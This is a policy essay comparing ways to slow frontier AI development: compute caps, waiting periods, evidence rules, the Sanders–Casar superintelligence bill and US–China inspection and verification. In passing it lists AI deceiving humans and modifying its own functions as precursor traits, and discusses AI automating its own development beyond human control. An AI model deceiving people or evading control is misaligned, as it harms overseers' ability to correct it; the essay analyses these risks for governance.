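Take the model from the earlier example, with 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters and a training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the insurer trains it three times on 100 million tokens of old claims, it uses

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or one hundred-thousandth of the original run. But under a cap of 10²⁵ that counts everything, the model was over the limit before the insurer started, so any further training would be illegal. If the law counted only new training, the insurer could go ahead, but a developer could also keep improving an old model with one run after another.

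MIRI's draft treaty handles this with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training, enough for the insurer to repeat its run about 280 times. A law would have to add up the runs that lead to each version of a model, or a developer could evade the limit by splitting a large run into small ones. It should count unrelated customers' runs separately, because otherwise about 280 insurers adapting the same model would use up the allowance.

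Many customers would fine-tune a model on the provider's chips, and a cap on research compute would need a way to count that work. Larsen and Dean's log has categories for research, customers' use of models, the company's own use, and monitoring, but a training job for a customer doesn't quite fit any of them. Counting it as customer use seems reasonable as long as the provider can't use the resulting weights or the customer's data for its own models.

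### Misuse filters, cheaper models and customers who build AI

A misuse filter blocks dangerous requests to a model. Larsen and Dean put the compute for running such filters in a separate category, and retraining one would normally be permitted research. But a filter that recognises instructions for making a weapon can also remove them from training data, and with small changes it might remove low-quality text too. Larsen and Dean count data filtering as capabilities research, so a company would have to record both how it trained each filter and what it uses the filter for.

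Distillation is a harder case, because customers and researchers both benefit from a model that takes less computing power to run. The small model is usually no more capable than the one it learned from, but if it does research nearly as well with a tenth of the computing power, the company can run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips. If AI did all the research labour, Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. A regulator could exempt distillation for customers from the cap on condition that the company's own researchers don't use the resulting models. Customers would keep most of the benefit, but an auditor would have to check internal use as closely as under a waiting period.

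Coding agents are the case most likely to cause trouble for customers. Suppose company A has released a new model but may not use it to develop a successor for 90 days. If the restriction applies only to A, a rival could use A's model for its own frontier research on the day of release. If it applies to everyone who uses the model, A has to find out which customer requests concern frontier research, which means also inspecting requests from customers such as hospitals.

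A better rule would forbid frontier companies to use any newly trained frontier model, their own or a rival's, for AI development until the wait ends. Company A would then only have to know whether a customer was one of a handful of frontier companies. A rival could still get access through a contractor, so the law would also have to make frontier companies responsible for work they pay others to do. This would leave some gaps, but it seems reasonable to accept them to avoid inspecting everyone's requests.

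The drug company is a good candidate for an exemption. With 10¹¹ parameters and 10¹² tokens of protein data, its model would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is below MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ but high enough to require advance approval, and it would become illegal if the cap fell to 10²³. An inspector could confirm fairly easily that the training data contains proteins and no code or conversation. The model may still help someone design a toxin. An evidence rule for dangerous biological models would address that risk directly, whereas a compute cap would affect safe and dangerous protein models alike.

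### When an updated model stops being an existing one

New reinforcement learning on a released model may be the most important case, because it is unclear whether the result still counts as an "existing model." GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet o3 scores about 18 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. A law that let companies train existing models without limit would leave one of the main sources of recent progress unrestricted. An exemption for existing models therefore has to apply to a fixed set of weights, with some allowance for repairs.

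A regulator could set the allowance by ability and permit any update that doesn't raise the model's score. But Epoch AI's scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction, so an update that adds three points might pass as no change. Four such updates a year would add 12 points, nearly as much as the frontier's recent rise of 14 points a year. To catch these small gains as they add up, the regulator should compare each update with the original release.

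If a law exempts every model released before it takes effect, companies have a reason to rush out their newest models in the final weeks, perhaps with less testing than usual. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by exempting only models released before they introduced the bill. Businesses that had started using a newer model in the meantime would then need a transition period.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

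In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which defines much of what it restricts by a model's capabilities. The bill would permanently forbid superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced AI and get its approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

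*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar issued before the full text, defines superintelligence as either AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition includes systems that people can "easily" modify to reach that level. This stops a company from avoiding the ban by leaving out the last bit of training, but it also makes a model's legal status depend on what other people learn to do with it. If someone published an easy way to make a 2026 model much more capable, a hospital's downloaded copy could become illegal even though the hospital had changed nothing.

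The bill reaches today's models more directly through its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in a libertarian magazine, explains that these are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and Reason and Roll Call between them mention the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
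- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company. Reason argues that this would outlaw the AI that frontier companies already make, citing the sponsors' statement when they announced the bill that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". People may disagree about whether doubling Anthropic's rate of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

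Reason seems to be right about the newest models, although a press release doesn't settle what a statute means, and a court might decide that research is automated only when AI does all of it. Anthropic has said that it meets its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", partly because of what its models do, so its lawyers would have a hard time arguing that those models don't greatly accelerate research.

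Other traits on the list could cover much weaker systems. Many ordinary chatbots can deceive a person if told to, and an agent that edits its own saved instructions arguably modifies its own functions. The drug company's protein model might help design a biological weapon. Because the bill forbids possession, a hospital that has downloaded a model's weights could break the law without doing any AI research.

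The penalties make this a practical problem. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that they include up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and Reason notes that criminal liability covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. A hospital's lawyers would have to advise it on what the law says, even though prosecutors would be unlikely to start with hospitals.

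This doesn't seem to be what the sponsors want. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke enthusiastically about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. But the sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for models already in use. Congress could exempt models released before a certain date, as long as nobody trained them much further. It could also limit the ban on possession to companies that develop AI.

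### The sponsors' case for a broad ban

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as a way to keep companies from building machines that humans cannot control. Sanders argues that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar objects to voluntary commitments based on how much risk companies are willing to take, and says no other industry works that way.

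Some people who build AI agree. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supports the bill because he thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

There is also a sound reason to restrict precursors to superintelligence. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities the next model will have, so a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect too late. This justifies restricting the development of more capable models with these traits, but it is a weaker reason to restrict possession of a model that people have used for a year without disaster.

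Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Cappelletti wrote in September that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democratic control from January may improve its chances, but the president could still veto it.

### Casar's narrower ban on self-improvement

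In early November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). According to Reason, Casar then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican support. Asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

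Much would therefore depend on which words Congress took from the larger bill. It could write either of these rules:

- No person may possess an AI system that can automate AI research.
- No frontier developer may use an AI system to automate AI research.

The two sentences express the same worry but have different effects on the hospital. If its model can do AI research, the hospital breaks the rule on possession by keeping a copy of the weights. The rule on use doesn't affect the hospital, which isn't a frontier developer and uses the model for patient records. That rule also lets the frontier company sell the model for other purposes.

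The rule on use has to define "automate." If the definition covers every task a person used to do, engineers at frontier companies couldn't ask a model to correct a line of training code. If it covers only research without human direction, a company could comply by having a person nominally approve the research. The choice affects how much the rule slows research, but ordinary users keep existing models under either definition.

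A narrow ban would also not cover dangers that have little to do with self-improvement. The larger bill's traits include the ability to hack and to help with weapons, and a model could have both abilities even if no frontier developer uses it for AI research. Congress would need an evidence rule or something similar to address those dangers.

### Restricting some abilities and promoting others

Forethought extends the idea of a narrow rule by proposing to restrict AI's most dangerous abilities while speeding up those that help society cope with the rest. This applies an older idea, differential technological development, which means trying to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones.

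Forethought considers the ability to do AI research the most worrying AI capability. If AI can fully automate its own development, models that people can easily control may quickly give way to ones they can't, and a small lead over rivals may become decisive. Forethought therefore suggests that an international project should have a monopoly on training runs that both exceed a compute threshold and aim to produce AI that can either meaningfully automate research on machine learning or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

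Companies could do other large training runs under one of two systems. Under the first, they would apply for permission and get it if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to work on automating AI research. Under the second, they could train without permission, but could not legally produce a model above the threshold if it was meaningfully better at automating such research. Forethought calls the first system more restrictive and the second riskier.

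With a high threshold, only a few companies would train models above it, so supervisors could work inside each company and test its models at regular intervals during training. A company would also have less reason to cheat than under a complete ban, since it could still make large profits from AI that can't do AI research. This argument would gradually weaken as compute requirements fell and more companies could train capable models below the threshold.

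Forethought wants to promote AI abilities such as forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, teaching, and helping people find agreements that benefit everyone. Governments could pay for these through grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy AI that meets a certain standard. Officials with an excellent forecasting model might see a dangerous development coming and have more time to respond. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to start their own race if they could use many of the most helpful models. Forethought suggests that the United States might gain if a rival had AI that was good at finding mutually beneficial treaties.

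The weak point of this approach is that a general model's helpful and dangerous abilities overlap. To forecast an election, a model has to find data, write a program to analyse it, notice errors and decide what to try next. It needs much the same skills to improve a training method. Epoch AI's capability index, which gives each model a single number, would make little sense if abilities were independent of one another. One reader of Forethought's proposal doubted that anyone could clearly separate AI that does AI research from other AI.

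Some abilities can be developed separately from others. A program that plays chess better than any human can't design a chip, and a cancer-screening model can't write training code. Forethought cites chess and Go as examples of narrow superintelligence and hopes for something similar in its preferred fields. But forecasting and policy advice require much broader knowledge than chess, so they are probably harder to isolate than work on medical images or proteins.

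A company could instead build a general model and make it worse at AI research, for example by leaving the relevant papers out of its training data. Forethought acknowledges that other people might then add the missing abilities through fine-tuning. A run as large as the insurer's would take 16 H100s about six hours. Teaching a model to do AI research might take much more compute, but even a run a hundred times larger would take the same chips less than a month. A company can refuse to carry out such a run if it keeps the weights on its own computers, but if people have downloaded the weights, it can't stop them from doing the run themselves.

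Differential development therefore seems most promising for specialised models and for general models that stay under a company's control. Forethought would accept a little more risk from dangerous abilities to get helpful ones, but admits that the difficulties may prove too great.

### Costs to users who remain free to use AI

A government can directly take away models already in use, as the Commerce Department did with two in June 2026. The harms of slower frontier research are mostly indirect. A hospital keeps its current model, but the models it can buy next year may be worse or more expensive than they would have been without the slowdown.

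One drawback is that existing models miss updates. A model whose training ended in 2026 has no information about a drug approved in 2027, though a hospital using it can often solve this by including the new information with its question. Security flaws are a bigger problem. If an attacker finds a way to make the model reveal patient records, the developer may have to retrain it. An evidence rule that delayed the repair by 25 days would leave the hospital with the unsafe version for that long. The law should let developers make urgent repairs immediately and supply the evidence afterwards.

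A rule could also harm customers by leading companies to refuse some requests, especially if companies have to control what customers do. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests, including some about AI development, to a weaker model. This is less disruptive than a refusal because the customer still gets an answer. But a drug company that needs help with the code for its protein model may get worse help because its request looks like frontier research.

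Such mistakes could easily outnumber the correct decisions. Suppose one in every 1,000 coding requests concerns frontier research, and a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the others. In a million requests, it would flag 950 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so 91% of the flagged requests would not concern frontier research. A company that decides which AI research to help with also decides how much help its competitors get, which was part of Jeremy Howard's complaint about Anthropic. Restricting only customers that are frontier companies would avoid most of these wrong flags.

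The largest loss may be the benefits of models that companies would have built without the rule. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank that opposes the Sanders and Casar bill, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. These benefits are uncertain, but so are many of the dangers, and it would be inconsistent to count only the dangers. But ITIF was arguing against a ban, and a temporary delay would sacrifice much less. If a future model would lead to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, a one-year delay would mean 10,000 more deaths, while a permanent ban would mean that many more every year until people found the treatment another way. Specialised medical models could reduce the loss in both cases, if the law allows them.

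Slower research may also mean that prices fall more slowly, since better methods make models cheaper to run as well as more capable. Some work on efficiency could continue even under a strict rule. AI Futures Project notes that people could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers. The group lists this as a pitfall because companies could use the efficiency gains for research once the pause ended, but customers would welcome them.

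A research-compute cap also gives customers more compute, about two and a half times as much as before in Larsen and Dean's example. That could mean lower prices, higher usage limits or more computation for each answer.

How long customers would come out ahead depends on how much the cap slows improvements in efficiency. Suppose that without a cap, the amount of work customers get from each chip triples every year, and that with a cap it only doubles. After t years, customers would get 3ᵗ times today's amount of work without the cap and 2.5 × 2ᵗ times with it, if the total number of chips stayed the same. The two are equal when 1.5ᵗ = 2.5:

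t = log 2.5 / log 1.5 = 2.26 years.

At these invented rates, the cap would give customers more work from models of today's ability for about the first two years and three months, and less after that. They would be worse off sooner if they needed abilities that today's models lack, or if the cap made investors less willing to pay for new chips.

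## How much time each rule buys, and where development could move

A rule's burden on customers and its safety benefit both depend on how long it delays development. The estimates for the rules come from different calculations, so it helps to imagine the same frontier company under each rule in turn.

All the inputs are illustrative. Without any rule, the company's training compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency sixfold, so a normal year's progress is equivalent to a 24-fold increase in compute with unchanged methods. The company finishes three models a year, and each makes its research 1.5 times as fast as it was with the previous model.

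### One company under each rule

Suppose a training cap freezes the company's runs at their present size. On Ho and colleagues' scale, multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of ability, so logarithms give the share of progress that remains:

ln 6 / (ln 4 + ln 6) = 1.79 / 3.18 = 56%.

A normal year's progress then takes about 21 months. A cap below the size of existing runs would add a setback at the start.

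If AI does so much of the research that efficiency grows twentyfold a year, the freeze leaves the company at ln 20 / (ln 4 + ln 20), or 68%, of the pace it could otherwise reach. That is still ln 20 / ln 24, or 94%, of its original pace, so the freeze does little more than cancel the speedup from AI.

If each model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a waiting period delays a company by a third of the wait per model, according to the delay formula. A company that releases three models a year therefore loses one full wait each year. The research-compute cap, which cuts capabilities research from 66% of compute to 15%, put a company about 13 months behind.

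| Rule | Time to make a normal year's progress | What happens to the delay later |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs frozen at their present size | 21 months | Grows by 9 months with each further year's progress |
| The same freeze, with efficiency growing twentyfold | 18 months, counting a year at the faster pace | Grows by 6 months with each further year's progress |
| Research compute cut from 66% to 15% of the total | About 25 months | Stays at about 13 months |
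| Waiting period of 90 days | 15 months | Grows with each new model |
| Waiting period of 14 days | 12.5 months | Grows with each new model |
| Two months of testing before release only | 12 months | None, though customers wait |
| Two months of testing before internal use | 14 months | Grows with each new model, and faster if one fails |

Testing before release doesn't slow the company's research, because its staff can use the new model from the first day. Testing before internal use has the same effect as a 60-day waiting period if every model passes. If one of the three models fails and needs two months of repairs and two more of testing, the yearly loss rises from 60 days to 100. The loss is no larger because the company can use the old model to finish the next one in 180 days.

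These figures don't all measure the same thing. Those for the two freezes come from comparing rates of progress in compute and methods. The figure for the research-compute cap is the time the company needs to buy back the compute it lost, and the figures for waiting and testing count days of research. The table can therefore show that a 90-day wait gains more time than a 14-day one, but not that a research cap gains exactly as much as four 90-day waits. The ranking also depends on how far ahead one looks, because a freeze delays the company less than the research cap does for anything it would normally have reached within about 17 months, and more for anything later.

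The most important assumption is how much AI speeds up AI research, because it affects the rules in opposite ways. A larger speedup weakens a freeze, since AI finds better methods faster, but strengthens a waiting period, since the company loses more by doing without its newest model.

Forecasters disagree about this by more than any delay in the table. In ronbodkin's model, changing how quickly AI improves at one kind of research judgement moves the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts by 20 months. The model also assumes compute grows only 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, progress under a freeze would continue at 64% of its former pace instead of 56%, and the research cap would put the company 17 months behind instead of 13.

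### When a rule binds only some developers

If one company slows down and another doesn't, the world gains only the time until the second company catches up. Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused to take part. A voluntary rule is especially weak because the companies most willing to adopt it are probably the most careful ones. One of the Institute for Progress's tests for near-term policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.

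The companies could agree on a common rule themselves. On September 3, 2026, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked them to do so immediately. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) call for a jointly negotiated framework that third parties can verify, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. But competitors that agree to hold back a product may violate antitrust law. Leicht and Singer note that some people think the president could use that law to block such an agreement. They also point out that the industry would first have to decide what to limit: models' abilities, their compute, or how companies divide resources between research and customers.

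A federal law would solve most of this inside the United States, but not in China. AI Futures Project estimated in August that American companies were about four to eight months ahead of Chinese companies in ability. If the American companies stopped completely, the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from training on the answers of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A slowdown in the United States would therefore leave Chinese companies with weaker models and worse algorithms to copy.

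Those two estimates give a rough idea of how dependent China is. Taking a year to close a six-month gap means moving at half the present pace. Suppose, then, that half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, and that a freeze on training runs cuts the American pace to 56%. The Chinese pace falls to

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 78%,

and the six-month lead lasts a little over two years. If Chinese progress didn't depend on American models at all, the lead would last about 14 months. The real figure could lie outside that range, since nobody has measured the dependence directly.

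*America First*, an essay written soon after the July letter, goes further and suggests that slowing American models might be enough to slow AI everywhere, without a treaty. It discusses Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model that has public weights and seems to have benefited from American models. As evidence against the suggestion, it notes that Chinese companies invented several techniques that American ones now use, and that they stay within months of the frontier with much less compute. Its argument is openly speculative, and it calls for an estimate of how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models, which would help settle the matter.

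### The argument from competition

The opposing argument is that an authoritarian government must not get ahead in a technology this powerful, so democracies should not give up any of their lead. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in an essay on two scenarios for 2028. The company says democracies have a substantial lead in compute, largely because of American technology, and that their main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. A training cap would waste that advantage by stopping the side with more chips from using them in larger runs.

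Anthropic tries to satisfy both concerns. Amodei wants a coordinated slowdown that gains a year or two without sacrificing the American lead. On AI Futures Project's figures, that looks barely possible without China's participation, because a domestic slowdown could gain at most a year or so. The group would have the United States speed up again if China were about to overtake it. But a 100-day training run has to start more than three months before anyone needs the result, so the government would have to act while a good part of the lead remained.

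Lifland considers the lead far too short to make AI safe. Leicht thinks the same lead is large enough that the "but China" objection will soon no longer stop Congress or the president from restraining American companies. Both could be right, since the lead could be long enough for a first step but much too short to make AI safe.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China has built the world's most extensive AI regulations over the past four years, including mandatory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. If American companies had to test their models before release, they would therefore not be alone. China's experience also fits the table above, in which testing before release takes up no research time. This is encouraging for people who want safer products, but it also suggests that release tests alone are unlikely to slow the frontier.

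### Copying, theft and relocation

A rival can start distilling a model from its answers once the developer releases it, so a rule that delays release by two months also delays copying by two months, while the developer can continue its research. If a waiting period blocks only AI research, rivals abroad may learn from the new model before its own developer can use it to build the next one. Someone mainly worried about China should therefore prefer a rule that covers release as well as internal research.

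A model can be stolen whether or not it has been released. AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign intelligence service, so by racing ahead they might give China the same abilities almost immediately. If companies slowed down and spent the time on security, the United States might end up with a larger lead at the stage when AI becomes most dangerous. But if security doesn't improve quickly, a company that slows down loses part of its lead and can still lose the rest to theft.

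Companies might also move the restricted work abroad. By the earlier estimate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 12,000 H100 chips 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that getting tens of thousands of chips takes very roughly half a year, citing Meta, which needed six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster. A company that already had a building and a power supply abroad would therefore need about nine months, half a year for the chips and 100 days for the run. It would gain little by moving in the first year of a freeze, but could gain a lot over several years. A company with working data centres abroad could move a run much sooner.

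Research experiments are easier to move, because most of them need few chips. The researchers can stay in California and run the experiments in another country. A law that covers only data centres on American soil would miss these experiments, so the law should cover any experiment an American company runs or pays for, wherever the chips are. Evidence rules are the hardest to escape by moving if they apply to every model sold in a country. The developer can train wherever it likes, but it must still provide the evidence before selling the model in that country.

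### What an inspector could see

An inspector outside a company can see large things such as buildings, power lines and deliveries of chips. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) think countries can probably monitor each other's frontier projects while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, the 12,000 chips in the example use about 17 megawatts. If efficiency improved sixfold a year for two years, a company could train an equally capable model in the same time with about 330 chips and half a megawatt, which would be easy to overlook among ordinary commercial buildings.

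The other rules restrict things that an outsider can't photograph:

| Rule | Visible from outside | Visible only with access to the company | Hardest to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Chip sales, data centres, electricity use | How long each run lasted and what it trained | Runs that need only a few hundred chips |
| Research-compute cap | Roughly how many chips the company has | Logs of every job, with its code and data | Capabilities research under another name, or on borrowed chips |
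| Waiting period | When the company releases a model | When training ended and what staff then used the model for | A few researchers asking the new model for advice |
| Evidence rule | Published reports and the released model | Test records, unpublished results and unreleased models | Whether the model behaves the same way outside tests |

One advantage of an evidence rule here is that an inspector can repeat a test. If a company says its model failed to break into a bank's software, another team can try with the same model. A waiting period depends on complete records made at the time, because nobody can repeat last month's research to find out whether a particular model helped.

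Company audits could supply these records within one country. A foreign government has less reason to trust those audits, and a company has more reason to fear what foreign inspectors would learn.

### Verification between the United States and China

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two countries can make a deal without trusting each other. Holding back is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is doing the same, so the deal needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The same logic applies to companies, whose situation AI Futures Project compares to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If all the companies trust the same risk assessments, each can slow down a little and watch whether the others follow, though one defection could restart the race.

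AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes the simplest proposal, "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside the frontier companies of both countries. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. They could also question employees and examine the hardware. According to the article, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the monitoring system exists.

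With this access, inspectors could enforce rules that they could not check by satellite. To find hidden AI research, they would start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each was for. They could limit how long AI agents work without a person, or stop agents from launching training runs. They could also look at the tasks in a company's reinforcement learning and allow training in medicine but not in programming.

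One of the two main objections is that inspectors would learn trade secrets. The article replies that inspection would change little, because states can already steal most of these secrets through bribed employees, cyberattacks or tampered hardware. This understates the risk. Theft takes time and sometimes fails, while an inspector with a login gets everything at once, and the country that is ahead gives away more than it learns. The article's precedent is the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads for more than two decades, but reading an AI company's code might teach an inspector how to build a better system, whereas counting warheads doesn't teach anyone how to build a better warhead.

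AI Futures Project takes this drawback more seriously but still thinks it could be worth accepting. Under an international deal, it would make all AI research public, which makes cheating easier to notice and gives nobody a secret advantage. It is less supportive of the United States doing this alone, unless China would steal the secrets anyway.

The other objection is that inspectors can't visit a project they don't know about. AI Frontiers proposes collecting production and sales records from the main chip makers and comparing the total with the chips that inspectors have seen. Satellite images and electricity use would be a further check. Chip production is so concentrated that this could work well, but small errors matter. If a country had the equivalent of 10 million H100s and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could do eight runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time.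 AI Futures Project calls chips outside an agreement "dark compute", and wants governments to keep the amount small from now on.

Technical methods could reduce the need for people to read secrets. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, distinguishes verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. Inspectors are a form of oversight. AI Futures Project gives examples that seem to fit the other two. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a statement about a computation is true without revealing the data, and a network tap measures the traffic between chips. Large training runs need many chips to exchange data constantly, so limiting that traffic can leave a data centre able to serve customers but not to train.

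Such methods also have to withstand attack by a government. A state that owns the building can open the machines, extract secret keys or flip single bits with a laser. Shih and colleagues describe the available mechanisms as varying in maturity, and Leicht and Singer call the science of verification nascent. AI Frontiers doesn't really dispute this, but argues that countries willing to admit inspectors needn't wait for the technology. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether countries would be willing to admit them.

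So far there is little sign of it. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over intent, access and verification could easily derail them. When American companies called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this response reflects the current rivalry and could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

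The terms of a deal matter as much as the inspections. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling, presumably of China's AI development, to encourage a mutual deal. Equal limits would be hard to agree on, because a common cap on training runs is a bigger sacrifice for the country with more chips, while a common ban on copying is a bigger sacrifice for the country that copies. The threat could also backfire, since China already suspects that the real purpose is to hold back its economy.

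If a deal did come about, AI Futures Project thinks it could gain years and perhaps decades, compared with about a year for a rule in the United States alone. A long agreement also creates a new danger, because unused computing power builds up and could drive very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. To address this, the group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both sides would lose their chips if they returned to racing.

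### Putting the rules in order

Delays from different rules don't simply add up. A freeze on training runs leaves better methods as the main source of progress, and a cap on research compute slows the search for those methods. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting research compute from 66% to 15% reduces the rate of software progress to about 51% of what it was. Together with the freeze, that leaves

0.51 × 56% = 29%

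of the former pace, provided the company can still afford a run of the present size. A normal year's progress would take about 41 months, a delay of 29 months. Added separately, the freeze and the research cap in the table give only 22. A waiting period could help in a similar way, by keeping the newest models from speeding up the search for methods.

AI Futures Project would begin with whatever is easiest to set up and move towards rules that work better but are harder to run. Its August plan has four options:

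1. Pause all improvement of frontier models, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
2. Require minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research.
3. Let companies use only older models, or models below a certain level of ability, for AI research.
4. Set a ceiling on each company's estimated risk.

The group recommends choosing either the minimum shares or the limit on research models, not both. This is a little surprising, because the shares gain time early and the limit gains it later, which is why elifland and romeo favour combining them. The group probably wants to keep things simple, since each rule needs its own audits.

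In August the group was confident that companies should slow down sharply once they would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for when that would happen ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to slow down sharply before then, but all wanted trials to begin immediately, ideally with a safety minimum of 5% to 20% of compute. By December, Lifland wanted an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed. The group has also argued that safety cases are the wrong way to slow AI for now, so the fourth option looks further away than it did in August.

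Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI soon, whether or not anyone has prepared for it. Without a better plan, they might shut down a company or two, ban new releases, or call in the chief executives and tell them that self-improvement is forbidden. To avoid that, he wants to prepare input limits, safety gates and speed limits, and thinks a slowdown can last only if it uses all three in sequence.

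The three types of rule seem to offset one another's weaknesses. An input limit can start early, because chips are easy to count, but it becomes less effective as methods improve. A safety gate can stop a dangerous model however little compute it used, but does not control how soon the next one may arrive. A speed limit does, and would matter most when AI does much of the research and a model could become outdated between two quarterly safety reports. It is also the hardest to write, because it needs a measure of ability that every company accepts, and OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about pretraining loss.
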